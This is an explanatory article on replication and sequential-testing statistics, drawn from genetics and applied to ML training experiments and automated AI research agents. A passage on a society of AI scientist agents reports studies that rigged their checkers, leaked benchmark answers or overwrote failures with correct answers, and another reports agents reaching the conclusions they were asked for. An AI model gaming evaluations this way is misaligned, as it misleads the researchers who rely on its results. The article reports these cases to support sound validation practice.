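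Zehetmayer and Posch also reanalysed measurements of gene activity from 36 patients with bone lesions and 36 without. They put 12 people from each group in the screening stage and kept the 200 highest-ranking of 12,625 measurements. They found 109 differences by pooling data from the two stages, and 37 using the confirmation data alone. Nobody knows how many of the 109 are real, so the simulations are better evidence that pooling finds more true effects.

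Pooling has two drawbacks. When the simulated studies kept five or fewer candidates, the false discovery rate rose as high as 11% instead of 5%. The pooled threshold also depends on the rule used to choose the candidates, so it is no longer valid if a researcher adds a favourite idea that failed screening. A test on the confirmation data alone keeps its error rate however the researcher chose the candidates.

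### Why geneticists gave up two stages but kept pooling

By 2009 many groups had dropped two-stage designs and were running the chip on everyone. Thomas and colleagues explain that chips had become much cheaper relative to custom panels, and that studies were finding small effects, which required large samples. They add that one full scan was faster to finish and easier to organise.

A full scan can also answer many questions that would each need their own short list of markers. The Southern California Children's Health Study team wanted to find markers for asthma and lung growth, and to learn which of them interacted with traffic pollution or tobacco smoke. A list covering all of this would have needed at least 12,000 markers. Each would have cost 17.5 times as much to read as a marker on a chip, making the list as expensive per person as 210,000 chip readings, so the team ran the full scan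 on everyone instead. Most of the 13 centres in the same research consortium made the same choice.

Geneticists still pool data, however, but now they combine whole studies. Tkachenko, Changalidis and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of Known and Identification of Novel Associations in Biobank-Scale Datasets*, combined genome-wide results for 679 traits from two biobanks, which are large collections of DNA and health records. Of the 37,148 markers linked to a trait in either biobank or in the combined data, only 9.5% appeared in both biobanks' results. Counting only associations found separately in both biobanks would have discarded most of the list, including any real ones that one biobank was too small to detect.

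Pooling can also weaken a result. *Meta-analysis across six global biobanks identifies recessive coding associations* compared the strength of 52 associations in the largest group of participants with their strength in all six biobanks together. Pooling made 39 of them stronger and 12 weaker, with a median increase of 15% in the test statistic. The link between asthma and the gene *FLG* was among those that weakened. This can happen when an effect is smaller in some populations than in others, or when hospitals record a disease differently.

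The economic reasons for abandoning two-stage designs do not apply well to training runs. A genotyping chip tests every marker in a person at once, but a training group usually needs a separate run for each idea. Cheaper compute lowers the price of both screening and confirmatory runs, so dropping bad ideas early still saves money. The argument for pooling data from the two stages still holds, as long as both measure the same gain.

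### Pooling in the 1,000-idea example

In the machine-learning example, the group screens each idea once and gives every apparent win eight more runs. One run in nine belongs to the screening stage, so π = 1/9 and

z_joint = 0.333 × z₁ + 0.943 × z₂

This is the average gain over all nine runs, divided by the noise in that average.

When the group used only the eight new runs, an idea had to score above 2.12 noise units to pass, and 1.7% of the useless ideas on the list did. With the same cutoff for the joint score, 6.6% of the useless ideas would pass, because the joint score includes the lucky screening results that put them on the list. To keep the rate at 1.7%, the group would have to raise the cutoff to 2.71.

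Suppose an idea gained 3.0σ in screening and averages 0.70σ over its eight new runs. Its score on the new runs is 0.70 × √8 = 1.98, which fails, but its joint score is 0.333 × 3.0 + 0.943 × 1.98 = 2.87, which passes. A second idea gained 1.7σ in screening and averages 0.78σ over its new runs. It passes on the new runs with 2.21 but fails on the joint score with 2.65. Pooling ranks the two correctly, because under the example's base rate and effect size the first has a 25% chance of being real and the second 11%, though both are unlikely to be real.

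Pooling makes almost no difference with eight confirmatory runs, but it matters more when the group can do only one or two. The next table shows the share of real improvements on the list that the group would accept, with cutoffs set so that 1.7% of the useless ideas on the list pass in every case.

| Confirmatory runs per idea | New runs alone | Joint analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 34% |
| 2 | 50% | 55% |
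| 4 | 81% | 83% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 98.5% |

Even with one run in each stage, pooling helps far less than in the genome study, where it almost tripled the power. The genome study had a loose screening cutoff and a very strict final one, so the markers that passed screening still differed widely in their screening scores. In the machine-learning example, the two cutoffs are closer together, and the real and useless ideas that passed screening have nearly the same screening scores. With one confirmatory run, pooling raises the cutoff by 0.96 noise units and the average score of a real improvement by 1.25.

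Pooling helps the group most when confirmation takes a lot of compute, because the screening run is then a large part of the evidence. But if confirmation takes a lot of compute because it uses a larger model, the two runs may not measure the same gain, and the simple weights above would be wrong.

The pooled average is also a biased estimate of an idea's gain. For a useless idea on the list, the average of all nine runs is 0.23σ too high, because it includes the screening score that got the idea selected. Thomas and colleagues therefore treat joint analysis as an efficient way to make discoveries, not as a replication, and want new data to measure the size of an effect.

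A group that wants to base its decisions only on new runs can still use its screening scores to set the significance thresholds for those runs. Robertson and Jaki (2025) use a first study's results this way in *Optimal weighted tests for replication studies and the two-trials rule*. An ordinary Bonferroni correction gives each of k candidates the same threshold, α/k, while theirs gives candidate i a threshold of wᵢ × α/k, where the weights wᵢ average one and depend on the earlier results. Because the weights are fixed before the new data arrive, the chance of any false positive stays at or below α. They found that this can substantially raise the chance of detecting at least one real effect, and that it still works well when effect sizes change between the two studies.

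## The case for an independent replication

Joint analysis treats screening and confirmation scores as separate pieces of evidence. Their random variation is separate because each run has its own seed, but if both stages use the same benchmark and code, any fault in these affects both scores, and pooling counts it twice. In an independent replication, an idea is judged only on evidence that played no part in selecting it. The most convincing replications also change the benchmark, the code or anything else that might have produced a false gain the first time.

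### Random noise and shared bias

Let g be an idea's true gain and b the part of its measured gain that comes from a fault in the experiment. Averaged over r runs,

measured gain = g + b + noise, where the noise has standard deviation σ/√r

and the expected squared error is

b² + σ²/r

More runs reduce σ²/r but don't change b². If b is 0.5σ, the typical error falls from 1.12σ with one run to 0.61σ with eight and 0.52σ with 64, and it stays above 0.5σ however many runs are added.

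A fault that adds the same amount to every score is harmless, because it raises the baseline equally. Faults are dangerous when they affect some ideas' scores more than others. For example, a new data filter might let test questions into the training set, or a change might make the model's answers longer when the scoring program gives long answers higher scores.

Suppose that 10 of the 980 useless ideas in the machine-learning example benefit from a fault like this and score 1σ too high in every run. Each has a 26% chance of passing screening, and those that pass have a 76% chance of passing the eight-run confirmation, compared with 1.7% for an ordinary useless idea. The group accepts about two of the ten, and the false share of its accepted ideas rises from 9% to 24%. Using 32 confirmatory runs instead of eight would make this worse, because those that pass screening would then have a 92%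 chance of passing confirmation. If the group scores the same eight runs on a different benchmark without the fault, that chance is only 1.7%.

Selecting the top results also concentrates these faults among them. Thomas and colleagues warn that when measurement errors bias some markers in a genome study, the most significant findings are more likely to be false. A training group should probably look for bugs in its best results first.

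### How genetics adopted its replication rule

Before chips could read the whole genome, geneticists usually picked a gene they suspected and tested a few markers in it. Kraft, Zeggini and Ioannidis (2009) report in *Replication in Genome-Wide Association Studies* that most associations from these candidate-gene studies failed to replicate. The samples were small, the significance thresholds were set without accounting for how unlikely each gene was to matter, and different teams often measured different markers. Ioannidis's 2006 review of breast cancer genes has "32 largely refuted candidates" in its title.

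Two US agencies, the National Cancer Institute and the National Human Genome Research Institute, convened a group of experts to decide what should count as a replication. The NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007), in *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, published its criteria in *Nature*. A replication should:

- have a large enough sample to distinguish the proposed effect from no effect;
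- preferably use an independent data set;
- study the same or a very similar trait in a similar population;
- find an effect of similar size, in the same direction, at the same marker or a near-perfect stand-in for it;
- reach significance first under the genetic model that the original study used;
- strengthen the evidence when combined with the original data, where possible.

Several of these criteria stop researchers from changing the claim after seeing the new data. One team linked the gene *DTNBP1* to schizophrenia in Irish families, and other European studies then seemed to confirm it, but each study reported different risk variants. If researchers test enough markers in a gene, one will look significant by chance in almost any sample. A training group would make the same mistake if it called an idea confirmed when the idea had raised a model's mathematics score in screening but only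 its coding score in the retest.

The working group also urged journals to publish well-designed studies that failed to replicate a finding, and praised a journal that had recently printed several such reports about a genome scan for Parkinson's disease. It accepted first reports without a replication if the authors made clear that the result was preliminary, but it wanted a replication before anyone went far with expensive laboratory work on the finding. According to Kraft and colleagues, by 2009 many leading journals would not publish an association without a replication.

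Larger samples alone would not have been enough. Common variants usually raise the odds of a disease by less than 50%, and Kraft and colleagues point out that subtle biases can produce apparent effects of about that size. The best-known bias is population stratification. If people with the disease have more ancestors from one region than the controls do, every variant that is more common in that region will look like a risk factor. A larger sample from the same clinics would show the same false associations with greater statistical confidence.

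A replication with a different design can reveal something that an exact repeat would miss. In one large study of type 2 diabetes, some of the strongest signals were in the gene *FTO*, but a second study that matched cases and controls for body mass index did not show the same association. *FTO* affects body weight, which in turn affects the risk of diabetes. The original association was real, but repeating the original design would not have revealed that body weight explained it.

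Thomas and colleagues regard a pooled two-stage study as discovery rather than replication. They recommend following it with an exact replication in a similar population, then with studies in deliberately different populations to see how widely the effect holds. If a team tries to do both at once and fails, it cannot tell whether the association was false or held only in some populations. Similarly, if a training group goes straight from a small screening run to a large model and the idea fails, the group will not know whether the idea never worked or only stopped working at the larger size.

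### How many runs a replication needs

Researchers tend to choose a replication's sample size based on the effect they have just observed. The winner's curse inflates the estimate of that effect, so the replication is too small. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* summarises work by Garner, who blamed this for many of the failures to replicate genetic findings.

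The number of runs needed to detect a true gain δ is

r = [(z_α + z_β) × σ / δ]²

where z_α is the significance cutoff in noise units and z_β depends on the desired power (1.28 for 90%). Because the formula squares δ, a modest overestimate matters a lot. If an apparent gain of 2.5σ is really 1.5σ, the replication needs (2.5/1.5)² = 2.8 times as many runs.

Say the group wants to replicate all 58 apparent wins from its screen, with at most a 5% chance of accepting even one useless idea. A Bonferroni correction sets the cutoff at 3.13 noise units.

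| Replication runs per idea | Power if the gain is 2.5σ, as measured | Power if the gain is really 1.5σ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 30% |
| 4 | 97% | 45% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 71% |
| 9 | Nearly 100% | 91% |

A group that takes the screening score at face value would choose four runs and expect to miss almost no real improvements. It would actually miss more than half of them, and might wrongly conclude that they were flukes.

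Zöllner and Pritchard (2007) proposed a correction that uses the selection rule itself. As *Genome-wide association reveals three SNPs associated with sporadic amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* explains, their method estimates an effect from the likelihood of the data given that the result was significant. For one screening run with normal noise and a cutoff c, this amounts to finding the δ for which a passing score would on average equal the observed score x:

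x = δ + σ × φ(u) / [1 − Φ(u)], with u = (c − δ)/σ

where φ is the normal density. With the cutoff at 1.645σ, a measured gain of 2.5σ becomes 1.8σ, one of 2.4σ becomes 1.5σ, and one of 2.06σ becomes zero, because useless ideas that pass average 2.06σ. The correction does not need a base rate or any other prior. It is still an estimate from a single noisy run, though. Planning on 1.8σ gives about six runs, which is too few if the true gain is 1.5σ.

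Shrinking the estimate towards the average idea can cause the opposite problem. At the example's 2% base rate, an idea that measures 2.5σ has a 22% chance of being real, so its expected gain is only 0.33σ. Planning on that gain would require about 180 runs per idea. But 0.33σ is an average over ideas that gain 1.5σ and ideas that gain nothing, and none of them gains 0.33σ. The group should plan on the gain the idea would have if it were real, or on the smallest gain worth adopting.

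### Validation that the search cannot use

Automated researchers make it harder to keep evidence independent. An AI agent may run hundreds of experiments against one benchmark and use the earlier scores to adjust each new idea, so its final result partly reflects that benchmark's quirks.

*The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) borrows a solution from fuzz testing, which looks for software bugs by running a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs. Few inputs cause a crash, so the fuzzer tracks which parts of the program each input reaches and keeps altering the inputs that reach new parts. This measure, called coverage, only guides the search, and a separate detector decides whether there is a bug. Similarly, a research agent could choose its next experiment using an easily measured sign of progress, such as whether the last experiment ruled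 out an explanation. Before claiming a discovery, it would need protected validation, such as a hidden test, a physical experiment or an independent review.

A group can keep validation results out of the search completely, or it can return a verdict without a score to the agent running the search. The first option is safer because even bare verdicts give the agent repeated chances to pass. If it submits 20 useless ideas to a validator with a 5% threshold, about one will pass by chance. A group that returns verdicts should therefore set a stricter threshold or limit the number of submissions.

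He and colleagues cite an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions for agents, as evidence that search scores mislead. The agents submitted whichever solution had the best validation score. Choosing the solution with the best hidden test score instead would have raised the share of competitions in which they won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap must be luck, since the best test score among many solutions is itself inflated. The claim that protected validation lowers the false discovery rate is still a prediction, and they propose a controlled test of it. Their own experiment, in which an agent discovered a hidden law in a simulated physics world, supports using a progress signal to guide the search.

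A hidden test still cannot show why a result came out as it did. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, want agents to try to disprove their own claims. They gave two agents data from the same US health survey and asked one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both succeeded by making defensible choices about whom to include and what to adjust for. The first reported p = 0.0006 and the second p = 0.855.

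The two results conflict less than their p-values suggest. In the same units, the first agent's estimate was −0.0045 points on a depression questionnaire per nmol/L of vitamin D, which falls within the second agent's confidence interval of −0.0050 to +0.0060. The second analysis was therefore too imprecise to rule out the first result. The exercise still shows how easily an agent can reach the conclusion it was asked for. Further analysis of the same survey would not settle the matter.

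Fa and Culjak would require each claim to come with the best attempt to refute it. An agent can make that attempt with almost no extra effort when it only has to reanalyse data. They also want experiments that could rule out competing explanations, since new analyses of old data cannot do this reliably. Training groups have an advantage because their agents can run such experiments themselves. For instance, if an agent credits a gain to a new data filter, it could train a model on a random sample the same size as the filtered data. If that model gains as much, the filter was not the cause.

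### Reporting a result after the benchmark has guided the search

A group with a separate set of test questions may still want to choose among its finalists and estimate their performance without leaving half the questions unused. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this, called SIREN, in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. It applies to searches over prompts and other settings around a fixed language model, where the search has already used one set of benchmark questions.

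The group first ends the search and freezes a shortlist of K candidates. It then takes a fresh pool of questions and splits it at random into a scoring part and a held-out part. If candidate k averages S_k on the scoring part and T_k on the held-out part, then

weight of candidate k = exp(S_k/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/τ)

estimate from this split = Σₖ (weight of k × T_k)

The group repeats this over many splits and averages the estimates. It uses every question for both selection and evaluation, but never in the same split. It then computes a confidence interval with a bootstrap, which randomly reweights the questions. The bootstrap accounts for each question's effect on both the weights and the held-out scores, so the interval includes the uncertainty from selection. The group can do all of this without running the search again.

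Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models on MMLU-Pro, a broad question-answering benchmark. They found that reporting the winner's own score could be too optimistic, and could even change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

The setting τ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidates. The main experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1, so a candidate that scores 0.8 gets only 1.22 times the weight of one that scores 0.6. The result is then close to the shortlist's average performance, which can be well below that of the single candidate a group would deploy. A smaller τ fixes this, but the theory requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. Picking only the top candidate needs an extra assumption about how far ahead it is. The guarantees also cover only the frozen shortlist, not what another search would have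 found. Every split uses the same kind of question and the same scoring program, so the method does nothing about faults in either.

### Agents that checked one another's studies

A second agent could act as an independent check, but agents often make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that the panel was worth about two independent votes. If the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, n judges are worth n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent ones. For nine judges to be worth two, ρ must be about 0.44, and at that correlation even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3. In *No. 036* of *The Hallway Track*, a newsletter about AI in science, Torres (2026) relays a similar experience from a protein design competition, where a separate reviewing agent helped but sometimes shared the other agents' assumptions.

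Running a study's code is a better check on it than another opinion. Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues let 936 agents from 35 laboratories do research, mostly about small language models, for twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how the agents posted 936 studies with their code and data and reviewed each other's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so many probably had the same blind spots.

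Agents that read only the text of a study were poor referees. In one test they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions disclosed the limitation. A guest editor then turned 276 referee criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. This shows that referees who read only the text could not tell which half of the major criticisms would overturn a conclusion. The figures do not measure the share of studies that were wrong, because referees chose what to criticise and could criticise one study several times.

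Reading the code also exposed faults that running more seeds would not have revealed. During an outage that stopped the referees, the agent editing the journal examined the code of three submissions and found a serious problem in each. One checking program looked up the answer key, one prompt contained the functions that the model was supposed to discover, and one script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked benchmark answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

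Other audits recomputed the main findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. That is good evidence that the agents reported their numbers correctly, but a result produced by leaked answers would also pass this check. The agents also misinterpreted null results. In 68% of 552 abstracts reporting them, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that there was none. Agents that do this would discard many good ideas after an underpowered replication.

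### What independence costs

The main objection to independent replication is that it wastes statistical power, since joint analysis detects more real effects with the same data. In an example from Kraft and colleagues, the first of three diabetes studies had 13% power to detect a variant that 40% of chromosomes carry and that raises the odds of disease by 20%. All three studies together had 82% power. A rule that every study must find the variant separately would almost always reject it. For some rare diseases, the first study may already have used nearly all the available DNA samples, leaving too few for a replication.

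Kraft and colleagues accept pooled data as a replication when different teams have studied different populations with different methods, as long as the combined evidence is strong and consistent. Pooling keeps the statistical power of a large sample, and the differences between studies make it unlikely that one fault affects all the data. Consistency matters because a single large study can make the combined result significant even when the others show no effect. A training group could similarly divide its confirmatory runs between two separately written training programs and score them all on several benchmarks. If an idea gains only with one program or on one benchmark, the group should investigate before adopting it.

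In the machine-learning example, ignoring the screening score barely reduces power with eight confirmatory runs per idea, so the objection matters mainly when there are very few confirmatory runs.

Guarding against a faulty benchmark may need no extra training, because the group can score its confirmatory models on a different benchmark. Ruling out a bug in the training code is harder, because it takes new runs with independently written code. The group could limit these runs to the nine or ten ideas that pass confirmation. At eight runs per idea, that would be about 76 runs, or 5% of the compute it has already used.

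## The case for deciding run by run how much to confirm

Every plan so far fixes the number of confirmatory runs in advance. In the machine-learning example, each apparent win gets eight runs and passes if they average more than 0.75σ above the baseline. If a candidate's first three runs average 1σ below the baseline, the other five must average more than 1.8σ above it for the candidate to pass. The chance of that is about three in 100,000 if the idea has no effect. A group that looks at results as they arrive can stop after the third run and use the remaining five for something else.

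The statistician Abraham Wald developed tests of this kind in the 1940s. In the example, the group would keep a running total for each candidate, adding each new run's gain minus 0.75σ. It would accept the candidate once the total rose above 2.12σ and reject it once the total fell below −2.12σ. The error rates would be nearly the same as with eight runs per candidate, about 1.7% in each direction, but the average candidate would need only 3.8 runs. The 58 apparent wins would take about 220 runs instead of 464.

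### What another run is worth

How long a group should keep replicating depends on the cost of a run and the cost of a wrong choice. Chick, Li and Hong (2026) argue in *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* that the group should derive both its budget and its error rate from these two costs instead of fixing either in advance.

Their example compares an option of unknown value with one whose value is known. Each measurement costs 1 and has a noise of 100,000. A decision-maker who has to choose the number of measurements in advance should take 207, for a total expected cost of 419, of which 212 is the expected loss from picking the worse option. One who can stop after any measurement takes 119 on average, and the total expected cost falls to 195. Clear cases end early, which leaves more measurements for the close ones. The number of measurements has a standard deviation of 164, which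 makes the schedule hard to predict. If each measurement cost an eighth as much, the best fixed number would rise from 207 to 594.

A training group could state both quantities in GPU-hours. If a change would save 1% of a million-GPU-hour final training run, missing it wastes 10,000 GPU-hours.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

Machine-learning researchers already use a simple version of this idea to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) credits Jamieson and Talwalkar (2016) with popularising successive halving. The method tests every candidate briefly, keeps the best fraction, gives the survivors more resources and repeats. With 64 ideas, keeping a quarter each time:

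| Round | Ideas | Units of compute each | Units in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
| 4 | 1 | 64 | 64 |

From each round to the next, the number of ideas falls by a factor written η in *HyperMC* (2026), and the resources per idea rise by the same factor, so every round uses the same total. The whole search takes 256 units, while giving every idea 64 units would take 4,096. If the first round counts as screening and the later rounds as confirmation, the confirmation share is 75%, far above the 13% in the genome study.

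A unit is usually a length of training, so a surviving idea can resume its paused run. The second round then needs only three new units per idea, and the total drops to 208. A unit can also be one complete run with a new seed, which makes the later rounds ordinary confirmatory runs.

Equal spending per round is convenient, but it is not the best response to noise. Suppose one of the 64 ideas has a true gain of 1.5σ, the others do nothing, and the group judges each round on that round's runs alone. Three ways of spending 256 runs compare as follows:

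| Plan | Chance of picking the real improvement |
|---|---|
| Four runs for every idea | 73% |
| Successive halving | 78% |
| Two runs for every idea, then eight for the best 16 | 91% |

Successive halving loses the real improvement 21% of the time in the first round and less than 2% of the time after that. Its last 64 runs all go to one idea, so they cannot change which idea is chosen. The third plan moves some of that compute to the start, much as two or three screening measurements worked better than one in the drug-screening calculations.

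The first round can be less precise when the candidates differ widely. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between seeds in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset it tested. The best settings had much closer scores. One run may therefore be enough to discard a bad setting, but not to rank the good ones. Small changes to a well-tuned recipe are probably also too close to rank from one run.

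Some of the noise is avoidable. *Revisiting Multi-Object Tracking Baselines* (2026), a study of software that follows objects through video, describes Hyperband runs that scored each candidate on its own sample of scenes, so a candidate could do well because its scenes were easy. Scoring all candidates on the same scenes removes that advantage. Prior knowledge can also save compute. *Provably Reduced Sample Cost in Prior-Guided Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) derives how clearly a prior must favour the best candidate, given the noise, to guarantee that successive halving needs a smaller budget.

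Hyperband, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2018, runs successive halving several times, each time starting with fewer ideas and more compute per idea. In the example, the first search would start 64 ideas at 1 unit each, the second 22 ideas at 4 units, the third 8 ideas at 16, and the last would give 4 ideas the full 64 units from the start. This protects against early scores that predict final scores badly, but it uses about 1,000 units instead of 256.

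### More repeats for close contenders

Successive halving gives every survivor of a round the same resources, even if one is far ahead and two others are nearly tied. Optimal computing budget allocation, which Chen and colleagues published in 2000, divides repeats according to how hard each candidate is to tell apart from the leader. As Du, Ryzhov and Gao (2025) set out in *Optimal Simulation Budget Allocation Under Unknown Sampling Variance*, the number of runs for candidate i should follow

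Nᵢ ∝ (σᵢ / Δᵢ)²

where σᵢ is its noise and Δᵢ its distance behind the leader. The leader itself gets

N_leader = σ_leader × √(Σ Nᵢ² / σᵢ²)

because every comparison involves it. Suppose three ideas trail the leader by 0.5σ, 1σ and 2σ, and the group has 150 runs. The rule gives 66 runs to the leader and 64, 16 and 4 to the others. The chance of picking the wrong idea is about 0.2%, compared with 1.5% if each idea gets an equal share.

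The true gaps are unknown, so the group must estimate them as it goes. *Simulation Strategies for an Efficient Local Search to solve Stochastic Scheduling Problems* (2026) describes the usual procedure: run each candidate a few times, estimate the gaps, allocate a small batch of further runs using the formula, and repeat until the budget runs out. It also notes that this framework does not allow candidates to share random numbers, which rules out savings like those from the shared video scenes.

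The method suits a short list better than a first screen. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that it can do worse than an equal split when budgets are small. If a good idea's first run is unlucky, the formula ranks it as clearly worse and assigns it few further runs. The formula is also designed to find a single best idea. A group that wants every real improvement should instead measure each idea's distance from the acceptance threshold.

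### Promotion rules for automated researchers

An automated researcher could make these choices by judgment instead of a formula. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) gave AI agents fixed budgets to choose laboratory experiments round by round, mostly using recorded results from published studies. The best of ten configurations succeeded in 72% of its trials. But the benchmark forbids measuring the same design twice, so it does not test whether agents know when to repeat a measurement.

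Systems that run training experiments often use an explicit rule to decide when to repeat a run. *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a team of agents that share one current best version of a program, called the champion. An agent changes the champion, trains the new version once and compares the scores. If the gain is more than two noise units, the new version becomes the champion. If the gain is positive but smaller, the agent reruns the new version with a second seed and promotes it only if both runs beat the champion. Otherwise, the agent discards the change.

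The rule is lenient. If the champion's score is exact, a change with no effect is promoted with probability

P(gain > 2σ) + P(0 < gain ≤ 2σ) × P(second run also gains) = 0.023 + 0.477 × 0.5 = 0.26

Nearly all of these false promotions come through the second-seed test, which a useless change passes half the time. A true gain of 1.5σ gets through 89% of the time. Applied to the 1,000 ideas in the machine-learning example, each compared with the same baseline, the rule would accept 18 real improvements and 256 useless changes. It would use about 1,480 runs, almost as many as the fixed plan, which accepted about nine real improvements and one false one.

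The rule looks better if most failed ideas make the model worse, because a change that worsens it by 1σ passes only 2.6% of the time. In one series of 93 experiments on training a small language model, the agents accepted seven improvements, or 8%. That suggests that many of the changes were harmful, or that the champion's recorded score was lucky. The improvements lowered the model's prediction error from 0.9777 to 0.9730 bits per byte of text. This total gain is nearly seven times the noise unit of about 0.0007, too large to attribute to luck. The average step was only about one unit, so some of the seven may not be real. One of them was a recalibration of the starting champion's noise floor, not a new idea.

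The noise estimate is also rough. The system starts computing σ once the second-seed test has produced three pairs of runs, and fixes the value at five pairs. With five pairs, the typical error in σ is about 30%.

### Why false promotions compound

When a group tests ideas separately, a useless idea that passes screening wastes only its own runs. In a shared program, promoting such an idea affects all later work, a problem Gao and colleagues call champion pollution.

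If the change is slightly harmful, every later version inherits the harm. A change that lowers the true score by 0.5σ still passes the rule 10% of the time when compared against an exact score, and ten such promotions would lower it by 5σ in total.

The champion's lucky score also becomes the score that new candidates must beat. If it is 1σ too high, the chance of accepting a true gain of 1.5σ falls from 89% to 50%. The inflated score makes further false promotions less likely, but the team can stall because it keeps rejecting good ideas. Rerunning the champion with new seeds would correct the score.

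A false promotion also misdirects the search. After each promotion, at least one of an analyst agent's next two proposals has to build on whatever feature seemed to cause the gain, even if the gain was luck.

The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* avoids some of these problems because it compares its rerun finalists with a fixed baseline and ignores the scores used to select them. In the reported experiments, it used ten seeds for both the baseline and the finalists. With that many seeds, a change with no effect would pass the agent's threshold of two noise units about four times in a million. A true gain of 1.5 noise units would pass 13% of the time, so the rule suits large gains. The two accepted policies beat their baselines by 15 and 5.2 noise units.

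Reseeding changed the winner in both spacecraft problems. For docking, a network 128 units wide had the best single score, 0.33 (lower is better), but averaged 0.61 on ten new seeds. A network twice as wide averaged 0.38, and its scores varied much less.

The agent then undoes each of its edits in turn to see which ones matter. This can remove useless changes that came along with good ones, but undoing edits one at a time can mislead. In the rendezvous problem, undoing any one of four edits made no clear difference, but undoing all four raised the average error from 0.10 to 0.19 metres, so the agent kept them.

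### Tests that stay valid however often one looks

Checking an ordinary significance test after every run raises its false positive rate. A two-sided test at the 5% level, repeated after each of ten equal batches of data, gives a false positive about 19% of the time. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) decides when an AI agent should keep a change to its own instructions by using a test that can be checked any number of times without this increase.

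The method gives the old and new versions the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It treats each remaining question as a bet. The evidence E starts at 1, and after each question

E ← E × 1.5 if only the new version is right
E ← E × 0.5 if only the old version is right

The agent adopts the change when E reaches 20. If the new version is no better, each bet is at best fair, so E does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that E ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter when the agent stops. For another error rate α, the threshold is 1/α.

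Eight wins in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ = 25.6. After one loss, the new version needs ten wins in total. Small improvements are hard to confirm, because E tends to shrink unless the new version wins more than 63% of the disagreements. Factors of 1.2 and 0.8 would lower that break-even point to 55%, but confirming a clear improvement would then take more questions.

The test also stops early only when it accepts a change, so a useless change uses its whole allowance of questions before the agent rejects it. Most changes may be useless. A group could add a rule for giving up sooner without increasing false acceptances.

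The 5% limit applies to each change separately, so false acceptances add up over a long series, though far more slowly than when an agent keeps every change that raises its score. The proof assumes that each bet is fair given the earlier ones. That assumption may fail when an agent designs new changes after seeing results on the same questions, and ZayxShawn leaves this to be tested by experiment.

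More test questions cannot remove the luck in a single training run, so when the change is to a training recipe, each bet would have to be a new run. Accepting a true gain of 1.5σ over an exactly known baseline would then take about ten runs. Wald's test needs fewer than four, partly because it uses the size of each gain and assumes that the group knows how large a real gain would be.

### Rationing false discoveries along with compute

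Alpha-investing controls errors across a whole series of tests. The group starts with a small allowance for false positives, called α-wealth. Each test uses some of it, and each discovery earns some back:

new wealth = old wealth − cost of the test + reward if the test finds an effect

In Foster and Stine's original version, a failed test at significance level a reduces the error budget by a/(1 − a), and a discovery increases it by the target error rate. With a 5% target, the group might start with a budget of 0.0475. Each failure at the 1% level uses 0.0101, so the budget covers four failures in a row. A success then adds enough for roughly five more tests. The procedure keeps the expected number of false discoveries to about 5% of the expected total number of discoveries.

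The account runs out when real improvements are rare or tests are weak. At the example's 2% base rate, tests at the 1% level lose wealth on average even with perfect power. To break even, the group would need to test at about the 0.1% level with nine runs per idea, or 9,000 runs in all. Screening first makes the method practical. About 15% of the 58 apparent wins are real, so the account breaks even at the 0.9% level with eight runs for each.

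*Cost-Aware Generalized α-Investing for Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Cook, Dubey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) presents a rule for choosing each test's sample size and significance level together. The rule uses the cost of samples and the prior probability that the idea works, and it is designed so that a test leaves the α-wealth unchanged on average.

The cost-aware rule prevents a researcher from building up a large allowance on easy tests and wasting it on doubtful ones. In one simulation, the first 100 hypotheses were almost all true discoveries and the next 100 were 95% null. An earlier rule made eight false discoveries in the second half, and the cost-aware rule avoided this. An automated researcher could exploit the earlier rule by submitting many trivial improvements first. But the cost-aware rule depends on honest prior probabilities, which a group may not have.

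### Waiting time and slow starters

Deciding run by run can leave computers idle. If a unit in successive halving is an hour of training on one GPU, a group with 64 GPUs uses all of them in the first round, then 16, 4 and finally 1. The search lasts 64 hours and uses 5% of the available GPU time, and the rest is idle unless the group runs other work. Most alpha-investing methods also require each test to finish before the next begins, though Cook and colleagues note that a later extension allows tests to overlap.

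Waiting matters less when the ideas are independent. The group could test all 58 apparent wins side by side and stop testing each one once its results are clear. Agents that share a champion can't do this as freely, because each promotion changes the baseline for experiments already under way. Extra GPUs also don't speed up the work proportionally. With four instead of one, the AutoScientists team's time per experiment fell by a factor of only 2.18, because the agents took as long as before to reason about each experiment.

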